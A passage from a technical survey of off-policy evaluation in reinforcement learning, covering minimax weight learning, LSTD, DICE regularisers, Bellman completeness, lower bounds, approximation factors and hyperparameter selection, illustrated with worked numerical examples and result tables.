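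The weights can give the correct policy value without resembling w. Suppose Q^π is the only critic and the weight class contains only constants. The average logged reward in the shop is 0.5, and a constant weight of 0.8 passes the test. The estimate is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is the correct policy value, even though the true weights are 3.6, 0, 0 and 1.2. If we add the constant function 1 as a second critic, its test requires the weights to average 1, so no constant passes both tests. The best compromise is 0.9, which raises the estimate to 0.9. The extra critic is valid, since w passes its test too, but it makes the estimate worse because the weight class is too small.

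An analyst can also combine a weight function v with a candidate Q by correcting J(Q):

J(Q) − C·E_μ[v·(Q − BQ)].

By the error identity, the error of this estimate is C·E_μ[(w − v)·(Q − BQ)], which is zero if either v or Q is correct. This property is called double robustness. Even rough weights can reduce the error. For the shop candidate with value 2.0, setting v to 3 for ordering on an empty day, 1.5 for waiting on a stocked day and 0 elsewhere lowers the estimate to 1.25 and the error from 1.2 to 0.45. The critics used to choose Q now have to approximate only w − v, which can be much smaller than w.

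### Linear classes and temporal-difference learning

Suppose the candidates and the critics are both linear combinations of the same d features, collected in a vector φ(s, a). Write Q as θ·φ, and let φ′ be the feature vector at (s′, π(s′)). Every critic gives a test result of zero when

E_μ[φ·(φ − γφ′)ᵀ]·θ = E_μ[φ·r].

These are d equations in d unknowns. Replacing the expectations with averages over the logged data gives least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD), a much older method. Uehara and colleagues show that minimax weight learning gives the same estimate of the policy's value, because it solves the transposed system.

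With unlimited data and a unique solution, LSTD gives the correct policy value if either Q^π or w is linear in the features. In the shop, a constant feature gives the same wrong value as before, 1.0, and a single feature that marks the target policy's action gives another wrong value, 1.33. Separate features for ordering on an empty day and waiting on a stocked day give the correct value, 0.8, because they can represent w, even though they cannot represent Q^π.

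The solution may not be unique, however, even if the features represent Q^π. Suppose one state always leads to another, which repeats forever, and all rewards are zero. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. When γ is 0.9 and the second state makes up two thirds of the log, the coefficient of θ is

(1/3)·1·(1 − 1.8) + (2/3)·2·(2 − 1.8) = 0.

Every value of θ passes the test, although only θ = 0 is correct. The log covers both states well, with density ratios of 0.3 and 1.35 if the target policy starts in the first state. The wrong values pass because the only critic is the feature itself, and no multiple of it equals w.

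### Approximation and complexity

With a finite log, a larger critic class reduces the error floor but increases the chance that some critic's test result is far from its expected value. The finite-sample theorem of Uehara and colleagues measures this cost by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how closely functions in a class can match random signs. For finite classes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit version. Let there be K critics, none larger than b in absolute value, and N candidates between 0 and C. With n independent transitions and probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's policy-value error is at most the sum of

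- C times the smallest worst-case test result in the value class,
- C²·‖w − f‖₁, for any f in the convex hull of the critics, and
- 2bC²·√(2·ln(2KN/δ)/n).

The factor of 2 in the last term allows for sampling error in the chosen candidate and in the best one.

In this example, state-action pairs are numbers between 0 and 1, the logged data are uniformly distributed, and the density ratio is w(u) = 2u. The critics are the 2^m functions that have a constant value of 2 or −2 on each of m equal cells of the interval. Their convex hull contains every step function on these cells with values between −2 and 2, and the closest one to w is at an L1 distance of 1/(2m). The table assumes C = 2, a million transitions, 100 candidates including Q^π, and δ = 0.05.

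| Cells | Error floor | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.068 | 2.068 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.288 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.186 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.219 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.599 | 0.601 |

The total of the sampling term and the floor is smallest with about 40 cells. Choosing a sign in each of 40 cells gives about a trillion critics, but finding the worst one takes only 40 sums, because the analyst can choose each sign separately. As n grows, the best number of cells grows like n^(1/3), and the total shrinks like n^(−1/3). The analyst can calculate the sampling term but not the floor, which depends on w.

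The sampling term depends on the number of critics only through a logarithm, but it is proportional to the maximum magnitude b of their values. Hoeffding's bound is therefore very loose for a density ratio that takes very large values only rarely.

### Choosing the test functions

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this penalty by dividing each test result by the size of the critic on the log. They start from weak Bellman equations, which require the residual to average to zero against each chosen test function instead of being zero everywhere. Let d be the temporal-difference error and E_n the average over the log. Their method keeps every candidate for which

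|E_n[f·d]| / √(E_n[f²] + λ) ≤ √(ρ/n) for all f in F.

For finite classes and a single target policy, ρ is of order ln(KN/δ), and λ is of order ρ/n. The division makes critics with large values on a few data points comparable with critics with small values on many. The constant λ limits the influence of critics that are close to zero on all the logged data. The same set of candidates yields confidence intervals for the policy value.

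If a multiple of w is among the test functions, the error bound is of order

C·√(‖w‖₂² + b²λ)·√(ρ/n),

where b is the largest value of w. In the earlier example with one rare pair, b is 100 and ‖w‖₂² is about 2. With ρ = 20 and λ = ρ/n, a million transitions give a square root of about 1.5, instead of the factor of 100 in Hoeffding's bound. With fewer than about 100,000 transitions, the b²λ term dominates.

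An analyst who cannot model w can use a test class that contains every candidate's Bellman residual. This controls the L2 norm of the residual but requires modelling BQ. Using differences between candidates as test functions requires no extra modelling. This approach generalises LSTD to nonlinear value classes, and van der Laan and colleagues use it to choose among fitted Q-functions. It can fail as in the two-state example, where testing with the difference between a wrong candidate and the correct one gives zero.

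Zanette and Wainwright measure the penalty for using off-policy data with a coefficient. It is the largest squared average residual under the target policy among the remaining candidates, divided by ρ/n. In the shop, with every function as a candidate and ignoring λ and constant factors, the coefficient is at most 2.64 if w is a test function and about 4 if the test functions are differences between candidates.

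Combining several test classes gives a coefficient no larger than the smallest coefficient of any single class, because each added test can only remove candidates. So the guarantee holds if, for example, either the model of w or the model of the Bellman residuals is correct. Combining classes also increases ρ, which widens the bound. If ρ is 20, doubling the number of test functions adds 0.7 to ρ and widens the bound by less than 2%. Adding a class a million times larger adds 13.8 and widens the bound by 30%.

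For linear value functions, Zanette and Wainwright use only d test functions, one for each principal direction of the logged features. Solving a quadratic programme with 2d linear constraints then gives the highest and lowest policy values among the value functions that pass the tests. But d small test results in perpendicular directions can combine into one that is √d times larger, so the error bound has an extra factor of √d, which is 10 for 100 features.

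### Regularisers in the DICE family

Even with suitable classes, the minimax problem can be hard to solve. DICE methods, short for distribution correction estimation, learn the density ratio by a search over weights v and Q-functions at the same time. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020) derive several of these methods from a single objective,

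E[Q(s₁, π(s₁))]/C + E_μ[v·(r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a))],

which the algorithm minimises over Q and maximises over v. The objective has no curvature in either variable, so gradient steps can circle the solution or move away from it. DICE methods add curvature by penalising large values of Q or v, and some also require the weights to be nonnegative or to average 1.

Suppose the penalty is (α/2)·E_μ[v²]. If Q is unrestricted, minimising over it forces v to satisfy the equation that defines the density ratio. Only w does so, and the penalty cannot move v away from it. The penalty changes Q instead. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

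Q − BQ = −α·w,

so J(Q) is too low by α·C·‖w‖₂². In the shop with α = 0.1, the learned Q-function gives a policy value of 0.27, while the weights still give 0.8. An analyst who reads the policy value from Q would be badly wrong, although the optimisation has worked perfectly.

Penalising Q has the opposite effect, leaving Q^π exact but shifting the weights. However, if the reward is removed from the objective, the solution for Q is zero. A typical penalty has no slope there, so the weights are then correct. Yang and colleagues consider eight combinations of penalties, rewards and sign constraints. The estimate from the weights is unbiased in six of them, and the estimate from Q in only one.

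These results assume unrestricted function classes. With restricted classes, even a requirement that w satisfies can change the estimate. In the earlier example with constant weights and Q^π as the only critic, requiring the weights to average 1 changes the estimate from 0.8 to 1.0.

Yang and colleagues also ran experiments on a grid world, a pole-balancing task and a robot arm. The weights gave the best estimates, and both constraints improved stability. When they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100, the estimate from Q failed to converge in the same number of steps, but the estimate from the weights barely changed. The doubly robust combination had higher variance than the weights alone. Its theoretical advantage requires either Q or the weights to be correct, and in practice both contain errors.

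A penalty can also help an analyst who needs the Q-function itself. In *Beyond the Return*, Huang and Jiang (2022) note that existing guarantees for learning Q^π with minimax methods required the critic class to contain every possible function. They add a strongly convex penalty on Q, averaged under a distribution the user chooses. With unlimited data, Q^π is then the only solution under that distribution, if the value class contains Q^π and the critic class contains one particular function.

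For the penalty ½·Q², this critic describes the discounted visits of trajectories that start from the user's distribution, with each start weighted by its true Q-value, Q^π. If the penalty is instead ½·(Q − G)², where G is a guess at Q^π, the weight becomes Q^π − G. If G equals Q^π, the required critic is zero, and the logged data no longer needs to cover the target policy.

### Critics learned from the log

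The analyst can also learn the critic class from the data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) does this with a method called Mixed-AC, which estimates the value of each state as a linear combination of features φ(s). The critics are linear combinations of φ(s) and predictions of the features one and two steps later. The method trains a neural network on one part of the log to make these predictions and fits the value function on the rest.

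The Bellman residual of a linear value function combines the current features, the expected next features under the target policy and the expected reward, so critics that include predicted next features can match much of it. Splitting the data matters because a critic fitted to the same transitions could partly reproduce the noise in their next states, which would bias the test results just as squaring the temporal-difference error does.

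Mixed-AC also mixes one-step and two-step residuals, giving weight α to the two-step part. With γ = 0.9 and both value error and residual measured in the supremum norm, the largest possible value error per unit of residual falls from 10 at α = 0 to 5.3 at α = 1. But the two-step residual requires multiplying two action-probability ratios, which increases the variance.

Biswas and colleagues compared the method with fitted Q-evaluation and with fixed kernel critics in two simulated environments and four robot-arm tasks, repeating each experiment 100 times. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated state values. For the robot tasks, the last two columns show how much the learned critics reduced this error compared with critics that use only the current features.

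| Environment | Fitted Q-evaluation | Fixed kernel critics | Mixed-AC, α = 0 | Reduction from learned critics, α = 0 | Reduction, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, fully observed | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.144 | – | – |
| Simulated, partly observed | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.019 | – | – |
| Open a door | 0.695 | 1.221 | 0.084 | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Open a drawer | 0.089 | 2.630 | 0.059 | 24% | −19% |
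| Press a button | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.003 | 83% | −53% |
| Open a faucet | 1.957 | 8.177 | 0.144 | 85% | −36% |

Mixed-AC had the lowest error in every environment except the simplest, where fitted Q-evaluation's error was one eighth as large. The learned critics explain only part of this advantage. In the door task they made no difference, so the eightfold improvement over fitted Q-evaluation must come from something else, such as the features or the importance weights. In the button task, the reported reduction implies an error of about 0.02 without them, which is worse than fitted Q-evaluation. At α = 1, the learned critics increased the error in three tasks. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the two-step residual already includes the information about future states that the learned critics would add.

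Mixed-AC estimated the policy value itself with a lower mean squared error than three DICE methods in five of the six environments. The exception was again the fully observed simulation, where the variant that Yang and colleagues recommend had an error of 0.004, compared with 0.047 for Mixed-AC.

For the comparison of state values, Biswas and colleagues chose the settings of all three methods in pilot runs using the true state values, which an analyst would not have. Choosing α from the logged data alone was difficult. One validation rule picked the best of five values in 39% to 65% of repetitions, depending on the environment, and another in only 3% to 39%. In the fully observed simulation, choosing α by the second rule gave a mean squared error of 0.82, compared with 0.15 for always using α = 0.

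The theory does not yet bound the error in the estimated values. Biswas and colleagues prove that the fitted objective is close to the best achievable one, up to a sampling term of order n^(−1/2), but their result takes the critics from the first stage as given. They caution that small test results need not imply small value errors unless the critic class is rich enough. The predictions also describe what happens under the behaviour policy, so they may be least useful when the target policy behaves very differently.

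## How large the class of value functions should be

In ordinary regression, adding functions to a class can only reduce its approximation error, though it also raises the risk of fitting noise. With unlimited data, a larger class is therefore never worse. In fitted Q-evaluation, a larger value class can be worse even with unlimited data, because it also allows more possible regression targets, and some of them may be far from every function in the class.

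### Realizability and Bellman completeness

A value class is realizable if it contains Q^π. It is Bellman complete if, for every function Q in the class, BQ is also in the class. A closed, complete class must be realizable, because repeatedly applying B to a bounded function in the class gives functions that stay in the class and converge to Q^π. But a realizable class need not be complete, as the shop example shows. A class containing only Q^π is complete, because BQ^π = Q^π. If we add a function f that is too low everywhere, the class is still realizable but no longer complete, because Bf is also too low and differs from f.

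| State and action | μ | Q^π | f | Bf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, order | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Empty, wait | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stocked, order | 1/3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stocked, wait | 1/3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The class still contains Q^π, but it is no longer complete, because Bf is neither Q^π nor f. Fitted Q-evaluation starts from zero, so the expected targets in the first round are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their mean squared distance is 0.167 from f and 0.467 from Q^π, so the regression returns f. In the second round, the expected targets are Bf, whose mean squared distance is 0.02 from f and 0.04 from Q^π, so the regression returns f again, as it will in every later round. Even with unlimited data, the estimated policy value stays at 0.4, half the true value, whereas the estimate was exactly right before the analyst added f.

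Adding still more functions can fix this problem. If the class contains every mixture of Q^π and f, the first round still gives f, but each later round removes 40% of the remaining error. The table compares four classes by their inherent Bellman error, which is the largest L2 distance, over all Q in the class, from BQ to the nearest function in the class.

| Value class | Inherent Bellman error | Limit of the estimated policy value |
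|---|---|---|
| Q^π only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Q^π and f | 0.141 | 0.4 |
| All mixtures of Q^π and f | 0.063 | 0.8 |
| All functions on the four pairs | 0 | 0.8 |

Each class contains the one before it, but the inherent Bellman error rises and then falls. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) calls completeness non-monotone for this reason. The third row also shows that fitted Q-evaluation can converge to the right answer without completeness.

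Standard error bounds include the inherent Bellman error as a term that more data cannot reduce. For realizable classes, Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, replaces this term with a factor that multiplies the sampling error. The argument uses the corrected loss of Antos and colleagues, which with unlimited data is

‖Q − BQ‖₂² − min ‖g − BQ‖₂², over all g in the value class.

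The subtracted part is the part of BQ that the class can't represent. It is small near Q^π, because the class can represent BQ^π exactly. Suppose its L2 norm is at most η times that of the residual Q − BQ, for every candidate Q. The loss is then at least (1 − η²)·‖Q − BQ‖₂², so a small loss guarantees a small residual if η is below 1. For the mixtures in the shop, η² is 0.2 and the squared residual is at most 1.25 times the loss. For the two-function class, η is 1, and the loss is zero for both f and Q^π. The analyst usually doesn't know η, because it depends on B. Zanette's bounds also apply to fitted Q-evaluation when it converges, because its limit minimises the same loss.

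### Lower bounds under realizability

Even with a better algorithm, realizability and good coverage are not enough to make completeness unnecessary. Several lower bounds prove this using problems that satisfy both conditions but that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of data.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider problems with H steps and d-dimensional feature vectors of length at most one. They assume that every policy's Q-function, not just the target policy's, is linear in the features at every step. The log consists of independent transitions that cover all feature directions equally, so the smallest eigenvalue of E_μ[φφᵀ] is 1/d, the largest possible value. Under these assumptions, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant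 error with probability 0.9. With a single step, ordinary least squares needs only a polynomial number of samples.

The construction has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step, and the log never includes the special states. A special state's feature vector is the sum of m perpendicular feature vectors, one for each ordinary state, divided by √m. If a certain action is worth v in each ordinary state, then by linearity the special state is worth √m·v. That action always leads to the next special state, so v is the value of the special state one step later. The special state's value therefore grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the last.

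In the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2). The policy starts in the first special state, so its value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to distinguish a mean reward of m^(−H/2) from 0, which takes on the order of m^H observed rewards. With 20 features and 10 steps, m^H is ten billion.

The result applies to every algorithm, but not to problems in which the density ratio exists, because the target policy here starts in a state that the log never includes. Covering all feature directions is a much weaker condition than covering the state-action pairs the target policy visits. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a similar exponential bound from 2021 that holds however the analyst chooses the data distribution, but in that construction too,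 no distribution covers everything that all policies can reach.

Wang and colleagues also give two conditions that avoid this difficulty. The first is completeness, which reduces the required sample size to a polynomial. The second is that the logged data have a distribution close to the target policy's. If looking one step ahead enlarges the feature covariance by at most a factor C_h at step h, the bound on the squared error includes the product of these factors. A factor of 1.1 at each of 50 steps multiplies the bound by about 117.

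In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that good coverage of state-action pairs is not enough either. In their problems, the value class has only two functions and contains the Q-function of every policy. The density ratio between any policy's state-action distribution and the data distribution is at most 16. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than order S^(1/3) transitions, where S is the number of states, fails on some problem in the family, and S can be arbitrarily large. They state the theorem for learning a good policy and note that the construction extends to evaluation.

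The difficulty comes from states that appear in the log but that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. If the log must come from a mixture of policies, the bound is the smallest of three terms: roughly S^(1/3), one exponential in the limit on the density ratio, and one exponential in 1/(1−γ).

A density ratio of at most 16 has an L2 norm of at most 4, so Miyaguchi's error bound holds with a small constant in these problems. But the analyst cannot estimate the Bellman residual well enough to choose between two candidates. A small critic class containing w would make that possible, with a sample size that does not depend on S. For evaluation, the lower bound therefore implies that no small critic class contains w for every problem in the family.

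### Whole trajectories

The log in these results consists of separate transitions. Real logs usually contain whole trajectories from one behaviour policy, which also show how later states depend on earlier ones. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that trajectories don't help in general. Estimating the policy value to within 1/(240·H) can take a number of trajectories exponential in H, even when there are only two actions, the value class contains only two functions, one of which is the target policy's Q-function, and the density ratio is of order H³ at most.

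The proof starts from a model with three kinds of state. Under the target policy, kind 1 leads to kind 2, kind 2 leads to kind 3, and kind 3 leads only to itself. From the third step on, the target policy is always in kind 3, which the log covers well. The behaviour policy nearly always takes the action that the target policy doesn't. That action halves the shares of kinds 1 and 2 at each step, so their ratio stays fixed, with kind 1 far more common than kind 2.

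Suppose that neither function in the value class distinguishes kind 1 from kind 2, and that there are so many individual states that the log rarely includes the same one twice. The analyst can then do no better than merge the two kinds. Because kind 1 is more common, the merged kind appears to lead back to itself, with probability at least 0.93 when there are 40 steps. The target policy seems to have at least a 2.6% chance of still being in the merged kind at the last step, but fewer than one in a trillion logged trajectories are in it at that step. The density ratio in the merged model is therefore exponentially large, and Jia and colleagues show that this ratio determines how much data the analyst needs in the worst case.

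An analyst with whole trajectories could tell the two kinds apart by looking two steps ahead. The final construction prevents this by inserting extra steps in which the behaviour policy often takes an action that redraws the state at random, which erases the connection between earlier and later states.

Trajectories do help if the value class is linear and contains the Q-function of every policy. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025) prove that a polynomial number of trajectories is then enough, provided that the analyst knows the behaviour policy and the density ratio of every policy is at most K. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, K⁵·H⁷·d³/ε² trajectories suffice for an error of ε. With K, H and d all equal to 10 and an error of 1, this is 10¹⁵ trajectories before constants, so the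 result shows what is possible in principle but gives little practical guidance.

| Result | Value class contains | Log | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function, linear in d features | Transitions covering all feature directions | At least order (d/2)^H |
| Foster and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function, two functions in total | Transitions, density ratios at most 16 | At least order S^(1/3) |
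| Jia and colleagues | Target policy's Q-function, two functions in total | Trajectories, density ratio of order H³ | Exponential in H |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function, linear in d features | Trajectories, density ratios at most K, known behaviour policy | Order K⁵·H⁷·d³/ε² is enough |

The first three rows are worst-case results. Their assumptions alone are not enough for a guarantee, but a particular problem that satisfies them may still be easy.

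### Approximation factors

All of these results assume that the value class contains Q^π exactly, which is rarely true in practice. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) studies approximation factors for linear classes that don't contain the true value function, assuming unlimited data. The approximation factor is the error of the estimate divided by the error of the best function in the class, both measured in the same norm. It multiplies the error from choosing the wrong class, which more data doesn't reduce. Ordinary least-squares regression has a factor of 1 in the L2 norm.

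The two-state example from the previous section shows how large the factor can be. The first state leads to the second, which repeats forever, and a single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Let γ be 0.9, let the log cover both states equally, and let the rewards be 0.07 and 0.17. The true values are then 1.6 and 1.7. The closest linear function in the L2 norm has θ = 1 and predicts 1 and 2. LSTD instead solves

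[½·1·(1 − 1.8) + ½·2·(2 − 1.8)]·θ = ½·1·0.07 + ½·2·0.17,

or −0.2·θ = 0.205. The solution is θ = −1.025, so LSTD predicts −1.025 and −2.05 even though every reward is positive. Its L2 error is 3.24, compared with 0.47 for the best linear function, so the factor is 6.8. Fitted Q-evaluation does even worse. Each round multiplies the distance from the LSTD solution by 1.08, so the estimates diverge.

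Amortila and colleagues show that, in the L2 norm, LSTD's factor is at most

√(1 + (γ·p/σ)²).

Here p is the largest factor by which averaging a function over the next state and then projecting it onto the features can increase its L2 norm. It is large when states that are common in the log lead to states that are rare in it. σ is the smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix A = E_μ[φ·(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] after the features are rescaled so that their covariance is the identity matrix. It is small when very different values of θ nearly solve the LSTD equations. In the example, p is 1.34 and σ is 0.08, which gives a bound of 15.1.

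In the supremum norm, with feature vectors of length at most one, LSTD's factor is at most 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A), where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A without rescaling. This bound does not depend on p because a small supremum error guarantees a good fit even in states that the log rarely includes.

If the log includes every state, another estimator can do much better in the supremum norm. It treats each distinct feature vector as a state, estimates the rewards and transitions between these states, and solves the resulting model. Its factor is at most 2/(1−γ), or 20 when γ is 0.9, even if A is singular. In the example, it recovers 1.6 and 1.7 exactly because the two states have different features. But it requires enough data on every distinct feature vector, and its estimate may not be linear.

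| Log and observations | L2 norm | Supremum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Log may omit some states | √(1 + (γ·p/σ)²), by LSTD | 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A), by LSTD |
| Log includes every state, analyst sees only features | √(1 + (γ·p/σ)²), by LSTD | 2/(1−γ), by modelling feature vectors |
| Log includes every state, analyst sees the states | 1, by modelling states | 1, by modelling states |

Amortila and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that no estimator can substantially improve on these factors in the worst case. For the LSTD entries, the lower bounds match the factors up to a constant when the factors are large. The factors apply to estimating the whole value function, which is harder than estimating the policy value.

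### Weighting the regressions by occupancy

Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge because the Bellman operator B may not shrink errors when they are averaged over the logged data. To fix this, van der Laan and Kallus weight each logged transition in the regression so that the weighted data match how often the target policy visits each state and action. They leave the regression targets unchanged.

Let β be a discount between γ² and 1. Suppose a trajectory starts from a random logged state, follows the target policy, and stops after each step with probability 1 − β. Let D be the distribution of the state-action pairs it visits. Then D is 1 − β times the distribution of the first pair, plus β times D moved one step ahead under the target policy. The moved distribution is therefore at most D/β at every pair.

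If two functions differ by e, their Bellman updates differ by γ times the expected value of e at the next pair. By Jensen's inequality, the mean square of this difference under D is at most γ² times the mean square of e under the moved distribution, and so at most γ²/β times the mean square of e under D. The operator B therefore multiplies L2 distances under D by at most γ/√β. If the value class is closed and convex, replacing two functions with the closest members of the class under D never increases the distance between them. Each round of weighted fitted Q-evaluation therefore brings the estimate closer to a single limit, whether or not the class is complete.

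The limit's error under D is at most 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best function in the class. With β = γ = 0.9, this approximation factor is 19.5, and it falls towards 10 as β approaches 1. But a larger β means following the target policy for longer, which can make the weights more variable. The result is consistent with the lower bounds of Amortila and colleagues because it measures error under D instead of under the log, and it requires the log to cover D.

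In the two-state example with β = 0.9, the weights are 0.1 for the first state and 1.9 for the second. Each round now reduces the distance from the limit by 9% instead of increasing it by 8%. The limit is θ = 0.96, which gives predicted values of 0.96 for the first state and 1.92 for the second. The fit is worse in the first state, which the target policy leaves immediately.

In the shop's two-function class, exact weighting puts Bf at the same distance from f and Q^π, so the regression can stay at f. Adding all mixtures of the two functions makes the class convex, and the method then converges to Q^π.

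The finite-sample theorem assumes that the analyst estimates the weights on a separate part of the log. It also assumes independent transitions, bounded rewards, and true and estimated weights below a fixed limit. Errors in the weights matter only where the class cannot represent the Bellman update, because a function that fits the expected targets exactly is the best fit under any weights. They therefore don't affect the bound when the class is complete. If the class is only realizable, their effect shrinks as the estimate approaches Q^π. For functions with s derivatives in d dimensions, the effect is proportional to the weight error raised to the power 1 + 2s/d, so when s equals d, halving the weight error divides the effect by eight.

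Van der Laan and Kallus estimate the weights with their fitted occupancy-ratio method. If one class contains Q^π, another contains the true weights, and coverage is good, both estimates converge to the true functions. The lower bounds don't apply because the method adds an assumption about the density ratio, as minimax methods do. Unlike those methods, it needs no critic class.

In experiments with small state spaces and exact weights, weighting prevented the divergence that occurred with ordinary fitted Q-evaluation. The gain was smaller on a pole-balancing task with estimated weights. Over 50 logs of 25,000 transitions each, weighting reduced the mean absolute error in the policy value from 6.00 to 5.15 and improved 44 of the 50 estimates. The median effective sample size was 76% of the log, so the two policies' visits were fairly similar, which left little for weighting to correct, and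 most of the error must have had other causes.

### Sparse additive models

A hospital may record hundreds of variables per patient but have only a few dozen patients. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the value class to make estimation possible in this setting. For each action, they model the Q-function as a constant plus a sum of smooth one-variable functions, and they assume that only k of the d variables matter. Each one-variable function is a spline, a combination of L fixed basis functions.

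With many variables, the model has more coefficients than the log has transitions, so the LSTD equations have no unique solution. Zhao and colleagues group the coefficients by variable and action. They allow a small error in each group of equations and choose the solution whose coefficient groups have the smallest total size. This tends to set whole groups to zero, which removes variables from the model.

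Let N be the total number of transitions. If the component functions have three derivatives and L grows like N^(1/5), the bounds with high probability are of order

- k·log(max(N, d))·N^(−3/10) for the largest error in the value function over all states, and
- k·log(max(N, d))·N^(−2/5) for the error in its average over states, for a deterministic target policy.

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the first bound takes about 10 times as much data, and halving the second takes about 5.7 times as much. The number of variables affects the bounds only through the logarithm. N can grow through more trajectories or longer ones, so the estimate can converge even with a fixed number of patients if later observations in a trajectory become nearly independent of earlier ones.

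A coverage condition replaces completeness. For every relevant combination of basis functions, the mean square in the logged data must exceed γ² times the mean square of the combination's expected value one step later under the target policy. The two-state example fails this condition because 2.5 − 0.81 × 4 = −0.74. Under the occupancy weights, the difference is 3.85 − 0.81 × 4 = 0.61, so the condition holds. Zhao and colleagues caution that longer trajectories can't make up for a behaviour policy that never provides this coverage.

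They compared their sparse additive estimator with a non-sparse spline method and a sparse linear version of fitted Q-evaluation. One simulation had 10 or 100 state variables and 20 to 50 trajectories of 20 to 40 steps. With 10 variables, the three methods performed similarly. With 100, the sparse additive estimator had a small bias throughout, sparse linear fitted Q-evaluation gave estimates that were too high when trajectories were short, and the non-sparse method occasionally gave extreme estimates. In a pole-balancing task with 4 real variables and 76 irrelevant ones, the non-sparse method's root mean squared error reached 358 in one setting, where the true value was 33.5.

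The true Q-function in the pole-balancing task is not additive, so the sparse additive estimator did well despite a misspecified class. But both experiments measured the error only at the state where every variable is zero, so they don't show how well the model predicts values in states where interactions between variables matter more.

### Smoothness classes and neural networks

Without an additive structure, the sampling error depends much more on the dimension of the state. For functions with s derivatives in d dimensions, the sampling error in the occupancy-weighted bound is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). With three derivatives, halving this error takes 5 times as much data in one dimension, 40 times as much in ten and 43 billion times as much in a hundred.

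Neural networks can approximate functions in these smoothness classes, but the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them. Van der Laan and Kallus exclude standard finite-width networks from their theory because the functions that a network of fixed width can represent don't form a convex set. The average of two such networks generally needs a wider one. Van der Laan and Kallus note that an extension would also have to account for optimisation error, since training may not find the best fit to each round's targets.

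Zanette's argument about the corrected loss doesn't require convexity, so it could in principle apply to a neural network. The analyst would need to know that the network captures most of the Bellman update for every candidate value function with a small residual, and widening the network doesn't guarantee this.

Using a pretrained network to supply features for a linear model doesn't avoid the problem either. The lower bound of Wang and colleagues applies to both learned and hand-crafted features. Even if a linear model can represent every policy's Q-function perfectly with those features, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

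## Choosing among estimates and classes with the data at hand

Analysts rarely know in advance which value class can represent most of the Bellman updates that matter, so they usually fit several Q-functions with different classes, penalties and training times, and then choose one. In ordinary regression, they would compare the candidates' errors on held-out data. They can't do that here because a log contains rewards and next states but no observed values of Q^π.

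Analysts use off-policy evaluation to tune the algorithms that learn policies, but the evaluation methods have settings that need tuning too. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Miyaguchi argues on a 2026 conference poster that methods that don't model the transitions have been kept out of safety-first uses such as healthcare and industry because there is no established way to tune these settings offline.

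### Selection criteria and optimality

In Miyaguchi's 2022 framework, each setting of fitted Q-evaluation corresponds to a regression procedure X, which turns a function f into an approximation Xf of the Bellman update Bf. Ideally, the analyst would choose the procedure that estimates the policy's value with the smallest error. The analyst can't measure that error from the logged data, so Miyaguchi sets a weaker goal.

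A selection criterion S gives each procedure a number and must meet two conditions:

- S(X) is never smaller than the policy-value error of the estimate that X produces.
- S(B) = 0, where B is the true Bellman operator.

A selected estimate is optimal for S if its policy-value error is at most the smallest S(X) among the candidates, plus a term that tends to zero in probability as the amount of logged data grows. If B is among the candidates, the error of an optimal estimate therefore tends to zero. Otherwise, the error is at most the smallest S(X) in the limit.

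The analyst doesn't need to compute S, and none of the criteria in the 2022 paper can be computed. However, the looser the criterion is, the less optimality guarantees. For example, setting S(X) = C for every procedure except B meets both conditions, because no policy-value error exceeds C. An estimate that is optimal for this criterion could still have the largest possible error if B is not among the candidates.

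The L2 criterion is 3·Ψ_L2(‖X − B‖₂), and the kernel criterion is Ψ_κ(‖X − B‖_κ*). In both, the norm of X − B is the largest norm of Xf − Bf over functions f with values between 0 and C. Selecting the procedure with the smallest total Bellman regret is optimal for the L2 criterion, and selecting the one with the smallest total kernel loss is optimal for the kernel criterion. Both results assume that the analyst fits the procedures on one part of the log and compares them on another.

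### L2 and kernel selection compared

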